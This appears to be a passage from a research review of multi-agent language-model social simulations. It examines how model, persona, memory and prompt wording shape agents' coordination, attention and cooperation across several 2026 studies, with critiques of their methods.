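V is the group's error, the difference between its total and the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. S is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, with each guess's predictive power measured separately and then summed. A third measure is how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error.

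Short records can produce positive values by chance, and agents that read the same feedback will move together without coordinating. Riedl therefore uses several null comparisons, which show what the measures look like without the coordination in question. One swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which breaks the link between an agent and its habits. Another rearranges blocks of rounds to disrupt patterns over time. The strictest uses simulated agents that make no attempt to coordinate. Each runs a binary search, always guessing the middle of the range that the feedback leaves open.

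Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what others might guess. On the basic test, the share of groups with significant synergy between pairs was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction. Compared with the binary-search agents, however, only groups with the added instruction showed extra synergy (p = 0.025). They were also the only groups in which three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than in the rearranged data. Lasting differences between agents appeared in more groups with personas than with the plain prompt, and in still more with the added instruction. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

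The conclusion depends heavily on the null comparison. The analysis that favoured the added instruction gave the opposite result when a straight-line time trend was removed instead of the binary-search pattern: the other two prompts passed and this one failed (p = 0.991). The binary-search comparison seems more relevant because it removes what agents would do from the feedback alone. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, and the positive finding comes from pooling all the groups. The three prompts also led to similar success rates with GPT-4.1.

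The added instruction told agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adjust their guesses to complement the group. The designer therefore supplied the idea of dividing up roles, much as the added sentence in GovSim supplied the reasoning about overfishing.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis for claims that a group is more than the sum of its agents. The analysis can detect coordination that a success rate does not reveal, but the result is a pattern in recorded guesses, and Riedl does not claim that it shows causation. In this game, agents can affect one another only through the "too high" or "too low" signal. An experimenter could remove that influence by giving a group feedback recorded from another group with the same target. Any synergy that remained could not come from the agents'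 influence on one another.

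## What happens when model, persona and history are varied in the same study?

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor and kept the others fixed. An experiment like that shows the effect of a prompt with one model, or of a model with one set of personas, but not whether the effect would be the same with other models or personas. To find out, researchers have to test combinations of the factors, as several studies from 2026 do at least in part. These studies rank the factors differently, and much of the disagreement seems to come from what each one measured and which settings it compared.

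### Model and persona in a mixed population

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network whose agents ran on different models. Each agent's persona came from a real agent on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, and its prompt contained that agent's name, biography and up to five old posts. The study used five open-weight models of similar size, and each run combined two, three or four of them, with ten agents per model. At each of 100 steps, about 30% of the agents got a turn, in which they could read a feed and then write one post or comment.

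The models swapped personas from run to run. If gpt-oss-20b played one set of ten personas in the first run, another model played the same ten in the next. A model therefore couldn't look popular just because it had been given personas that others tended to like.

The outcome was comments per post, the number of comments an agent received from others divided by the number of posts it wrote. An agent that gets 50 comments on ten posts scores 5, while one that gets 20 comments on two posts scores 10. The table shows how much of the variance in this measure each factor explains by itself. These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

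| Factor | Two models (100 runs) | Three models (90 runs) | Four models (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Own model and partners' models | 27.8% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Which run it was | 35.0% | 21.9% | 4.9% |

In the two-model runs, persona mattered more than the model when measured by raw comment counts. Roytburg and Ippolito explain that some personas post more than others, and an agent that posts more gets more comments. That is a good reason to divide by the number of posts. But the simulator had evened out posting between models by temporarily barring a model's agents from posting when they exceeded their share by more than five percentage points. It did not do the same for personas, so the raw counts included the personas' differences in volume and left out most of the models'. When the researchers switched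 the rule off in test runs, GLM-4 agents wrote 74% to 83% of all posts and received most of the comments. On a real platform, differences in volume would affect which agents get attention, and if they were included, the model might matter more on raw counts too.

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence grows as more models are added. The third row suggests that it stays nearly flat when the partners' models are also counted, with combined shares of 28%, 27% and 32%. In the two-model runs, an agent's comments also depended on which model the other ten agents used, and counting this raises the share of variance explained from 10.2% to 27.8%. The four-model runs all had the same four models, so differences in partners could not explain any of the variance there. Variance shares also depend on the mix of conditions, which changed along with the number of models. Leaving out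 every run with GLM-4 cuts the own-model share in two-model runs to 2.3%, and leaving out every run with Magistral-Small raises it to 25.2%.

The gap between model and persona in the two-model runs is also fragile. The regression fitted 43 personas but only five models, which gave persona more chances to match noise. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested the predictions on held-out data, model and persona each explained about 7% with two models. With four models, the model still explained 32%, while predictions from persona were worse than guessing the average.

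The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did, with the other assignments unchanged. The size of gpt-oss's advantage varied a good deal between runs, but the advantage rarely reversed. In 86 of the 94 two- and three-model runs with gpt-oss, agents running on each of the other models commented on its posts more often than they would have if choosing at random.

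The study provides less evidence about joint effects, because its regressions add a term for the model to a term for the persona but include no term for particular combinations. If Magistral is dull as a poet but fascinating as a security auditor, that difference ends up in the unexplained variance, which is 51% to 59% even with model, persona and run included. Exchanging the personas never reversed the average pull of gpt-oss or Magistral within a set of runs, so any joint effects were probably too small to cancel the models' own effects.

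The tests of the feed show one joint effect. Each agent normally saw posts in a partly random order, and under this feed Qwen agents commented on gpt-oss posts 19% more often than chance. This rose to 35% when the order was almost random, and the preference disappeared (−3%) when all agents saw the same ranking. Roytburg and Ippolito take this as evidence that the ranking did not create gpt-oss's popularity. That seems right, but it also means that gpt-oss's advantage depends on a feed that lets agents choose.

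No prompt mentioned which model an agent ran on, so other agents could respond only to the text it wrote. Once the regression included the style and length of the posts, model and persona each added at most one percentage point. An agent's model therefore affects how many comments it attracts by changing what other agents read. That text is part of their interaction context, so the result bears on whether the causes are separate.

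### Moving memories between agents

The simulated network varied the model and the persona but let each agent's history develop on its own. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) set the history directly. Their world has fifty agents, all running Qwen3.5-122B, with different personas and no assigned goal. The agents post, send private messages and join group chats, and each writes its own memory. The code periodically saves complete copies of the agents, which the researchers can test without disturbing the world.

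The transplants started from a run of a world with one extra agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Copies of twenty ordinary agents received this agent's memory but kept their own personas, and copies of the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agents' memories. Each copy completed 40 tasks that yielded 105 measurements of personality and behaviour. The table gives the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance the authoritarian agent ever reached.

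| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of hybrid fall between the two originals in their distance from the centre. The authoritarian memory adds 0.41 to the distance of an ordinary persona and 0.33 to that of the authoritarian one. If the effects of persona and memory were additive, the agent with both would be at 0.98 instead of 0.90, so their interaction looks small. This calculation is rough because two agents equally far from the centre could differ from it in different directions. The small advantage of memory over persona (0.60 against 0.57, p = 0.02) also deserves little weight, since all twenty pairs share one donor.

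In an undisturbed run, much of what memory contributes to behaviour is itself an effect of the persona. All the agents began with empty memories, and the authoritarian agent's memory came to differ from the others' because of what its persona did, how people responded to it, what it chose to write down and some luck. The 0.71 gap between the original agents can be split into 0.38 from changing the persona while the memory stays ordinary, and 0.33 from then changing the memory as well. Because the second part is largely an indirect effect of the persona, the split does not mean that behaviour is half persona and half experience. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors are coupled, and note that an anxious persona would probably remember being ignored where a task-focused one might not.

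To separate the effect of events from that of the persona that recorded them, an experimenter could feed the authoritarian agent's incoming messages to an agent with an ordinary persona and have it write its own notes. If those notes affected a recipient as much as the originals did, the events would be responsible. If they had much less effect, most of the original effect would come from the first agent's authoritarian voice.

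Alisch and colleagues also swapped the states of the authoritarian agent and one ordinary agent, then restarted the world, so that each kept its persona but had the other's memory and conversation history. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. The ordinary agent took no actions in 24 hours with the authoritarian agent's state, compared with 49 when it kept its own. The authoritarian agent took four with the ordinary agent's state.

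The apparent dominance of history over persona may partly reflect imitation, because the transplant included the transcript of the agent's own recent turns. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and a long record of doing nothing is an easy pattern to continue. The transplants into saved copies moved only the memory and had more moderate effects. Moving the memory without the transcript in a live world would show how much of the silence came from imitation.

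Another exchange involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. The agent that kept Jacquelynn's persona but received Leonard's state sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when it continued undisturbed. More than a third of the 1,148 went to Leonard's former regular partners. One of them, Mary, stopped writing to the agent that still had Leonard's persona and started writing to the one with his memories. When the researchers exchanged only the pair's personas, the agents' activity changed about as much, on average, as in the state transplants, but their preference between private messages and public posts hardly changed. Persona and history may therefore control different parts of behaviour. However, these averages cover only six transplanted agents, and some measures could not be calculated for all of them.

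The ordinary runs also contain evidence about how persona and model combine. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from the same start, so the runs differed only through random sampling and the timing it produced. Twenty-three pairs of agents stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row in four or more of the ten worlds, compared with about 12 expected if each agent kept its usual number of partners but chose them at random. Something about those personas made them likely to pair up. With the same personas on Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more worlds, where chance alone would have produced about two such pairs and an effect of the original size about four. These counts are small, but they suggest that the personas' effect on who pairs with whom depends on the model.

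### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

In both studies, the researchers controlled every agent in the society. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) instead put thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, where each had about 400 sessions among other people's agents. They varied the file that describes an agent's personality, the underlying model, and the file that holds its operating rules and memory settings. One agent with default settings served as the baseline.

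Personality had the largest effect, mainly because it made reply length vary very widely. The model and the operating rules had more moderate effects, on rhetorical style and on how many topics an agent engaged with.

This reverses the ranking in the simulated network, where the model mattered more than the persona. However, Wilson and colleagues measured what an agent wrote, while Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much attention others paid to it. A personality file that describes an agent as terse can shorten its replies almost by instruction, but it doesn't directly control whether others comment. The personality files may also have differed more from one another than biographies drawn from the same website, which would make personality look more important.

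Thirteen agents are also too few to cross three factors properly. Even two settings per factor would give eight combinations, with one or two agents in each, so any difference between two agents could come from their configuration or from the conversations they happened to find. The advantage of the deployment is that thirteen agents hardly change a large platform, so the social environment stays about the same whatever the researchers do to their own agents.

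### Does interaction on Moltbook leave a lasting change?

If agents on Moltbook change one another for longer than a conversation, the community's history should affect its later behaviour. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by examining whether the meanings of words settle, as well as whether new words spread. New words do spread there. More than 521 agents used "crustafarian", a word for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the platform, and it reached over 80 sub-communities.

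A separate model, trained for each of eight weeks, represents each word as a vector based on the words around it. Drift is the cosine distance between a word's vectors in consecutive periods. It averaged 0.23 on Moltbook, 0.12 on Reddit and 0.11 on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Topic does not seem to explain the difference, because drift was low on all eight Reddit forums tested, including four whose subjects matched Moltbook's.

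They then tested whether a word that drifts more than usual in one period also tends to do so in the next. The average correlation was about 0.17 on Moltbook, 0.31 on Reddit and 0.62 on PTT, though the PTT figure comes from monthly data over many years. The Moltbook correlation was no higher than would be expected if the weeks were in random order (p = 0.41). Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with fixed weights generate their usage anew each week instead of building on earlier conventions.

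The correlation is a poor test of lasting change. If a word acquires a new meaning in the third week and keeps it, its drift would be low, then high once, then low again. This gives no positive correlation even though the change is permanent. The correlation detects only words whose drift stays above or below its usual level for several periods in a row.

The comparison with a young human forum is also less reassuring than it looks. Because Moltbook was new, Lin and colleagues checked the first eight weeks of a Reddit forum about programming with AI. The correlation there was significant, which they take as evidence that Moltbook's newness does not explain its result. But the correlation was 0.08, about half of Moltbook's, so the human forum shows more memory than Moltbook only if the measure is significance rather than the size of the correlation.

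The explanation assumes that nothing accumulates outside the weights. But old posts stay on the platform, and at least the agents that Wilson and colleagues deployed had memory settings. In the fifty-agent society, accumulated notes changed an agent's behaviour even when its weights and persona stayed the same. A more direct test would copy agents that have spent several weeks on Moltbook and compare the copies' answers off the platform with and without what the agents had stored there. The high drift on Moltbook is evidence that usage there is unsettled, but it could also come from changes in which agents post each week.

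### Effects that add and effects that combine

Studies of simulation design vary more factors together than the Moltbook work could. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports 595 simulations of a social network, each with randomly chosen settings for seven factors. The factors were the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the base model, the shape of the follower network, whether like-minded agents started close together, whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers, whether a biased news account was present, and the mix of personalities. In most runs, the researchers created the personalities by fine-tuning each base model in 25 ways on social media posts. Surveys during each run tracked the agents' opinions.

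The base model explained 9.0% of the variance in how much consensus changed, more than any other factor. It also explained 26.6% of the variance in how easily a classifier could tell the conversations from human ones. Whether agents saw their own survey answers explained another 26.4%, as agents that saw them began to write about little else and became much easier to detect. The number of agents explained the most variance in how often opinions shifted (23.0%, against 20.0% for the model), but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues suspect that their survey method caused this.

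Starting like-minded agents close together had the same kind of effect on how opinions clustered in the network, regardless of the model or population size. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also report that the news account and the survey answers had additive effects on detectability. This is true but almost uninformative, because the news account had no measurable effect by itself, and a factor with no effect will usually look additive.

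The effect of seeing one's own survey answers depended on the model. The table shows the average change in consensus, on a scale where 1 means everyone gives the same answer.

| Base model | Answers hidden | Answers visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur (a Llama model trained on human behaviour) | −0.095 | −0.095 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.067 | +0.015 | +0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.107 | −0.004 | +0.103 |
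| Gemma-3-4B | +0.002 | +0.042 | +0.040 |

Only Qwen's difference meets the study's strict threshold (p < 0.001). Comparing Qwen with Minitaur still suggests a joint effect of model and context, since the same text prevented most of the loss of consensus in one model and had no effect in the other. The effect of visible answers on conformity also depended on group size. Visible answers made no clear difference to how often agents who changed their minds joined the majority in groups of 64 or 256, but raised that rate by 6 to 8 percentage points in groups of 1,024 or more.

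The model's effect on consensus may arise because groups on different models start with different opinions, which the study mentions only as a limitation. Average initial consensus was 0.86 for Minitaur, 0.85 for Qwen, 0.79 for Llama and 0.73 for Gemma. Minitaur groups lost the most consensus, followed by Qwen and then Llama, while Gemma groups gained slightly. A group that starts near unanimity has little room to gain consensus and much more room to lose it. Starting every model's groups from the same spread of opinions would show how much of the difference remains.

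*Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller and more orderly design. It crosses four team sizes (three to nine members), four types of goal, two kinds of team (similar or diverse expertise) and three simulation frameworks, giving 96 combinations with up to ten scenarios each. GPT-4.1 wrote all the conversations. GPT-5-chat then labelled each remark, for example as a suggestion or a disagreement, and marked whether longer passages contained behaviors such as planning or reaching consensus.

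The type of goal made the clearest difference. Teams that had to carry out a plan spent more of the conversation managing time and coordinating tools, but teams that had to negotiate did not disagree much more than the others. Teams were polite under every framework and goal, which suggests that the politeness comes from the model, although a study with only one model cannot confirm this. Diverse expertise had no significant effect, perhaps because personas on one model tend to behave alike.

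The effect of team size depended on the framework. In Sotopia, where agents take turns, the measures went up and down with no clear trend as the team grew. In Scripted, consensus rose steadily, but one central process generates the entire conversation, so there are no separate agents reading one another's messages. The rise therefore shows how GPT-4.1 writes scenes with more characters. Most of the detailed results on goal type also come from Scripted, so they are weak evidence about what goals do in a group of agents.

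Here too, changing the "goal type" changed the situation as well as the objective, because a model wrote a concrete scenario for each team and goal, such as organising a community fair or dividing a budget between projects. A team organising a fair has schedules to discuss, whatever its goal. Separating the effects of objective and situation would require giving different goals to teams in the same scenario.

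### The trouble with identical agents

In the runs of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, as in most simulations, all the agents share a base model. Replacing Qwen with Gemma therefore changes how each agent responds to what it reads, and it also changes the agent's social environment, because Gemma now writes everyone else's messages. The experimenter can't tell from the result which change mattered.

Let Y(a, b) be the outcome for an agent on model a whose partners run on model b. The usual comparison replaces model A with model B everywhere, and it has two parts:

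Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing one agent while its partners stay on A. The second is the effect of then changing the partners. A study with identical agents measures only the left-hand side, so a large effect of "the model" could come almost entirely from the environment. The same problem arises when every agent gets a new goal sentence or the same kind of memory.

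In the fifty-agent society, for example, agents stayed in lasting contact with 3.2 others on average. When Alisch and colleagues ran one world with Gemini 3.8 Flash for every agent, the number rose to 39 out of a possible 49. Lasting contact depends on both agents, so we can't infer from this result how many partners a single Gemini agent would keep among 49 Qwen agents. It might keep writing to agents that have stopped answering.

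Identical agents can also hide an effect completely. If every agent in Roytburg and Ippolito's network ran on gpt-oss, the average agent would receive exactly as many comments from others as it wrote to them. The model's ability to draw more than its share of comments could not appear, because there would be no agents on other models to draw them away from.

Mixed populations supply the missing terms, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). Roytburg and Ippolito used them, as did researchers who replaced one or two of the five agents in GovSim fisheries. But setting the partners' model does not fix their messages, because the partners still react to the new agent. If it is rude in the first round, their messages are different in the second, and by the tenth it has partly made its own environment.

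Scripted partners solve that problem by sending the same messages whatever the agent does, so researchers can change the agent's model or persona without changing what it reads from others. Like a fixed transcript, scripted partners show how the agent responds but not what the group would do, so each condition also needs runs with live partners.

### What a full design would cross

No study so far varies the model, the prompt and the history together and also separates an agent from its partners. The table lists the factors such a study would need, with two settings for each.

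| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | A | B |
| The partners' model | A | B |
| Goal | Long-run income for oneself | Long-run income for the group |
| Persona | Cautious | Domineering |
| Events behind the stored memory | A group that kept its agreements | A group that broke them |
| Persona that wrote the memory | Cautious | Domineering |

The last two rows deal with the coupling that Alisch and colleagues describe. Agents with each persona would read the same record of events and write their own notes. The experimenter would then give the notes written under each persona to agents with every persona. The prompt would need to state the goal and the persona in separate sentences, whereas the newcomer's prompt in GovSim set both at once.

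These factors have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and each needs repeated runs to tell joint effects from chance. Ten runs of each would make 640, slightly more than Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran. Their study had more possible combinations (1,024) than runs, so they could examine factors only singly and in pairs. Roytburg and Ippolito's 214 runs took about 3,500 GPU-hours, so 640 similar runs would take roughly 10,000, and adding scripted partners to every combination would take even more.

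An experimenter who can't run every combination could drop some and give up on estimating effects that involve four or more factors at once. The pairs of factors that matter most for the dispute are the agent's own model with its partners' model, the model with the goal, and the persona with the memory. Models A and B should ideally be versions of one model from before and after post-training, so that they differ only in post-training.

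## Does the outcome survive a change of wording?

A designer has to put every goal, persona and rule into words, and can word each one in many ways. If the objective and the environment are what cause an agent's behaviour, rewording either one without changing its content should not affect the outcome.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points for each round.

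| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for each | 0, and 5 for the other |
| Agent defects | 5, and 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Defecting earns an agent more in any single round, whatever the other agent does. But two agents that always cooperate end up with 30 points each, while two that always defect end up with 10 each.

### One persona in three formats

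Every agent had the persona of a strategic participant who maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table. Both agents in a pair used the same model and persona format, and each condition had 30 runs.

Cooperation differed between the paragraph and the bullet list by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In October the same team published a longer study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), with nearly the same figures and the remaining comparisons. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with brackets around those that could easily be due to chance.

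| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | (−1.2) | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | (−0.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | (−6.3) |

GPT-5.2 pairs cooperated in 98% of choices with the paragraph and 23% with the bullet list. No simple rule, such as "lists make agents selfish", fits all the models. The table had almost the same effect as the paragraph with GPT-5.2, but the same effect as the bullet list with Gemini.

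If a reply still cannot be parsed after one retry, the code counts it as a defection, so a format that led to more malformed replies would make the agents look less cooperative. This seems unlikely to explain gaps of 75 points, and it is easy to check because the researchers logged the unparseable replies.

### Do the three texts have the same content?

The paragraph and the bullet list differ slightly in content as well as layout. In the paragraph, "while staying competitive" qualifies the instruction to seek an advantage. In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction with the same rank as maximising payoff. Competing and maximising payoff can conflict in this game, because an agent trying to earn many points has a reason to cooperate with a willing partner, but an agent trying to beat its partner should defect.

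Comparing the bullet list with the table is a stricter test, because both contain the same four instructions, word for word. Cooperation still differed by 74 points for GPT-5.2 and 63 for Claude. However, the table also labels maximising payoff as the "Goal" and staying competitive as the "Style". These labels rank the instructions, and an agent that reads competitiveness as a matter of style could reasonably cooperate more. Adding the same labels to the bullet list would show whether the labels or the layout caused the difference.

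The three texts differ slightly in content. Most people would probably still take them as the same brief, and a researcher would summarise all three with the same sentence in a paper.

The brief also doesn't settle whether to cooperate or defect, which may be why wording has so much influence. The agents know that the game ends after round ten. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so by the textbook argument both should defect there. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. "Maximise your long-term payoff" can therefore justify either steady cooperation or steady defection. Wording might have much less effect in a game where the goal clearly favours one action.

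### The same persona against a fixed opponent

Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four simple programs, one of which always cooperates. Against that program an agent earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so its average payoff reveals how often it cooperated:

payoff per round = 5 − 2 × (share of rounds in which the agent cooperates)

GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. That is the largest possible gap, so in nearly every round the table agents must have defected and the paragraph agents must have cooperated. The bullet-list agents earned 1.46 points less than the table agents, so they cooperated about 73% of the time. The results table lists these values beside those for pairs of copies.

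| GPT-5.2 persona written as | Cooperation with a program that always cooperates | Cooperation with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bullets | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

The paragraph and the table appear interchangeable in tests on pairs of copies, but they produce opposite behaviour with the always-cooperating program.

Ye and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to interaction. Changing from paragraph to bullets altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points when averaged over the four programs, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. The effect also grew for Claude (from 32 to 78 points) and Gemini (from 7 to 36), but shrank for DeepSeek (from 10 to 1). Copies could plausibly amplify a small difference, since one defection can provoke another. But the average includes a program that always defects and one that plays at random, and neither responds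 to what the agent does. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the agent's last move, would be a fairer comparison than the average.

The prompt also changes. An agent facing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed but unknown policy. An agent facing a copy is told that the other player is also run by a model and has the same prompt framing. This description must affect the table persona's choices, because they already differ in round one, before any interaction. The agents facing the always-cooperating program defected from the start. Those facing a copy cooperated in 97% of all choices, which is possible only if at least 70% of them cooperated in round one. Giving agents that face a copy the fixed-policy description would separate the effect of the description from that of the partner's behaviour.

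### Rewording the game

In another test, the researchers kept the persona in prose and reworded the rules. The standard version names the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised version describes a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. A third version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier with a potentially higher reward.

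The moralised version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard one. The largest difference between any two versions was 9 points for DeepSeek, 3 for Claude and 9 for Gemini, though Gemini's difference could be due to chance. Gemini cooperated less under the moralised version than under either of the other two.

These versions differ more in content than the persona formats do. "Exploit" adds a moral judgement, and the risk-based description misrepresents the game, since a cooperator can end a round with nothing while a defector always gets at least one point. Both rewordings also drop the name of the game, which a model may associate with published results.

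Wording seems to have had another effect, which the researchers did not set out to measure. If the moralised version added 19.3 points, cooperation with the standard version was at most 80.7%. Yet GPT-5.2 pairs with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona test. The published prompts for the two tests state the same payoffs in different sentences, and only the standard version in the framing test adds that the goal is to maximise total points. These differences in wording are the most likely reason for the gap of at least 17 points.

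The format of the agents' memory had less effect. The agents saw the history of past rounds as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest change was 6 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 points for Gemini. With 30 runs, Gemini's change could be chance or a real effect, so memory format may still matter for some models.

### Payoffs against context in 2023

An earlier paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), compared the effect of a game's description with that of its payoffs. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 four games with the same two actions but differently ordered payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always better; in Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is always better; and in the other two games, the best action depends on what the other player does. The paper presented each game in five contexts: a summit of heads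 of state, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model made 300 choices for each combination of game and context.

GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It largely cooperated in two games and defected in the other two, except between friends, where it cooperated whatever the payoffs. Llama-2 responded to both the game and the context, but somewhat more to the game. Context mattered more for GPT-3.5, but this ranking means little because the model defected most of the time in every condition. Its strongest factor scored 0.016 on the study's measure of importance, compared with 0.186 for GPT-4's.

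GPT-5.2's 75-point change shows that models have not steadily become better at looking past the description to the payoffs, although the two studies tested different things. Lorè and Heydari's contexts differ in content as well as wording, because a friend and a rival are different relationships. They also put the context in the system prompt and the payoffs in the user's turn, so any priority that training gives to system prompts would have favoured the context. Ye and colleagues tested newer models but never changed the payoffs, so their results cannot show whether payoffs or framing matter more.

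Ju, Williams and colleagues had already found in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2024) that simulations of opinion dynamics responded to minor changes in wording and even in whitespace.

### Wording and structure in an echo chamber

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two players and two actions. To test a more open setting, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network in which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent keeps a fixed position, sees its neighbours' recent posts, and can post, repost, reply or stay silent in each of 15 rounds. The network counts as more of an echo chamber when more of the reposts and replies are between agents on the same side.

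In the May paper, Ye and colleagues rewired the network so that neighbours more often agreed, while every agent kept the same number of neighbours. The share of same-side interactions among GPT-5.2 agents rose from 46% to 54%. In addition, the share was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did. These are changes to the environment itself, so they fit the old scheme.

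The October study reworded the agents' profiles from bullets to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but with prose profiles they more often replied to or reposted agents on other sides. The same-side share fell by 5 points, whereas rewiring had raised it by 8. On a second measure, which corrects for how much each side interacts overall, the rewording had a larger effect (0.194) than the full range of rewiring (0.145). But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same rewording raised the same-side share by 7 points.

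The two versions again differ slightly in content, because the bullets give an agent's position as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose gives it only in words.

Some of the May results were not replicated in the team's own October follow-up. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, only the change in activity had a significant effect. The follow-up's stricter statistical tests cannot fully explain this difference, because the estimates changed too. The effect of the longer feed on the second measure fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

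### A cause that is neither objective nor environment

In the persona test, the payoffs and rules stayed the same, and the agent's aim stayed at least very nearly the same. When the description changed, cooperation changed too. The description is therefore a cause by the interventionist test, but it is hard to classify as either environment or objective. Rewriting a list as a table doesn't give the agent a new goal or change what happens when both agents defect.

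In reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm receives the reward as a number, which has no wording. The closest counterpart to wording is the encoding of observations. A network may learn faster from one encoding of a maze than from another, but the reward keeps correcting it during training, so agents with adequate encodings can end up taking the same route. GPT-5.2 gets no such correction during a game, because it receives its points, like the catch in GovSim, only as text in which somebody has described them.

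This is unsurprising if every line of text is evidence about which character is speaking. Layout is evidence too, since some kinds of writers use bullet lists more than others, and any difference between two texts could matter to the model. What layout indicates about the character must depend on the model's training, which would explain why the same change affects GPT-5.2 and Gemini so differently.

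### Other methods are sensitive too

One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Older simulations depend on their starting conditions, and studies of people depend on who takes part and how the researchers phrase the questions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but reply that other fields have developed ways of handling such sensitivity. In a multiverse analysis, for example, researchers run every reasonable version of their analysis and report how many support the conclusion. Simulations with language models need their own procedure because the possible variations are texts, and nobody can tell by reading two texts whether a model will respond to them alike.

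The reply justifies auditing, but it doesn't show that language models are more sensitive than people. Lorè and Heydari mention an experiment in which people made different choices depending on whether the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. A model that responds to moralised rules may therefore be imitating people accurately. People seem much less likely to go from 98% to 23% cooperation because of bullet points, but the only way to find out is to give the three texts to human players.

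DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation changed by only 1 point in one comparison of formats, but it changed by 8 points between the paragraph and the table, and by an average of 10 between the paragraph and the bullets when the model played against the fixed programs. The 1-point result is the basis for a second objection, that sensitivity to format is a flaw of particular models and that objective and environment remain adequate categories for the others. This objection is partly right, and it is a good reason not to generalize about "language-model agents" from one model.

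A model's behaviour can also stay the same after a change of wording because the persona has no effect on it. If DeepSeek agents cooperated with their copies whatever the persona's instructions were, for example, changing the persona's format would make no difference. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the instructions themselves and check that the agents' behaviour changes to match.

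### Changing the design or only its description

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), which sorts these effects by whether they come from changes to the design or to the representation. Design changes alter the simulated system, such as its model, the agents' goals, the length of their memory or the network. Representation changes alter only how the agents read about the system, such as the format of a persona, the order of instructions or the form in which past events appear.

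The researcher first writes down the claim and what would count as preserving it, then decides which changes have a meaningful counterpart in the social process being studied. If the result depends on one of those changes, such as who is connected to whom, the claim holds only under the conditions that support it. If the result depends on a change with no such counterpart, such as using bullet points, the claim is "implementation-sensitive". Ye and colleagues apply this label to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably.

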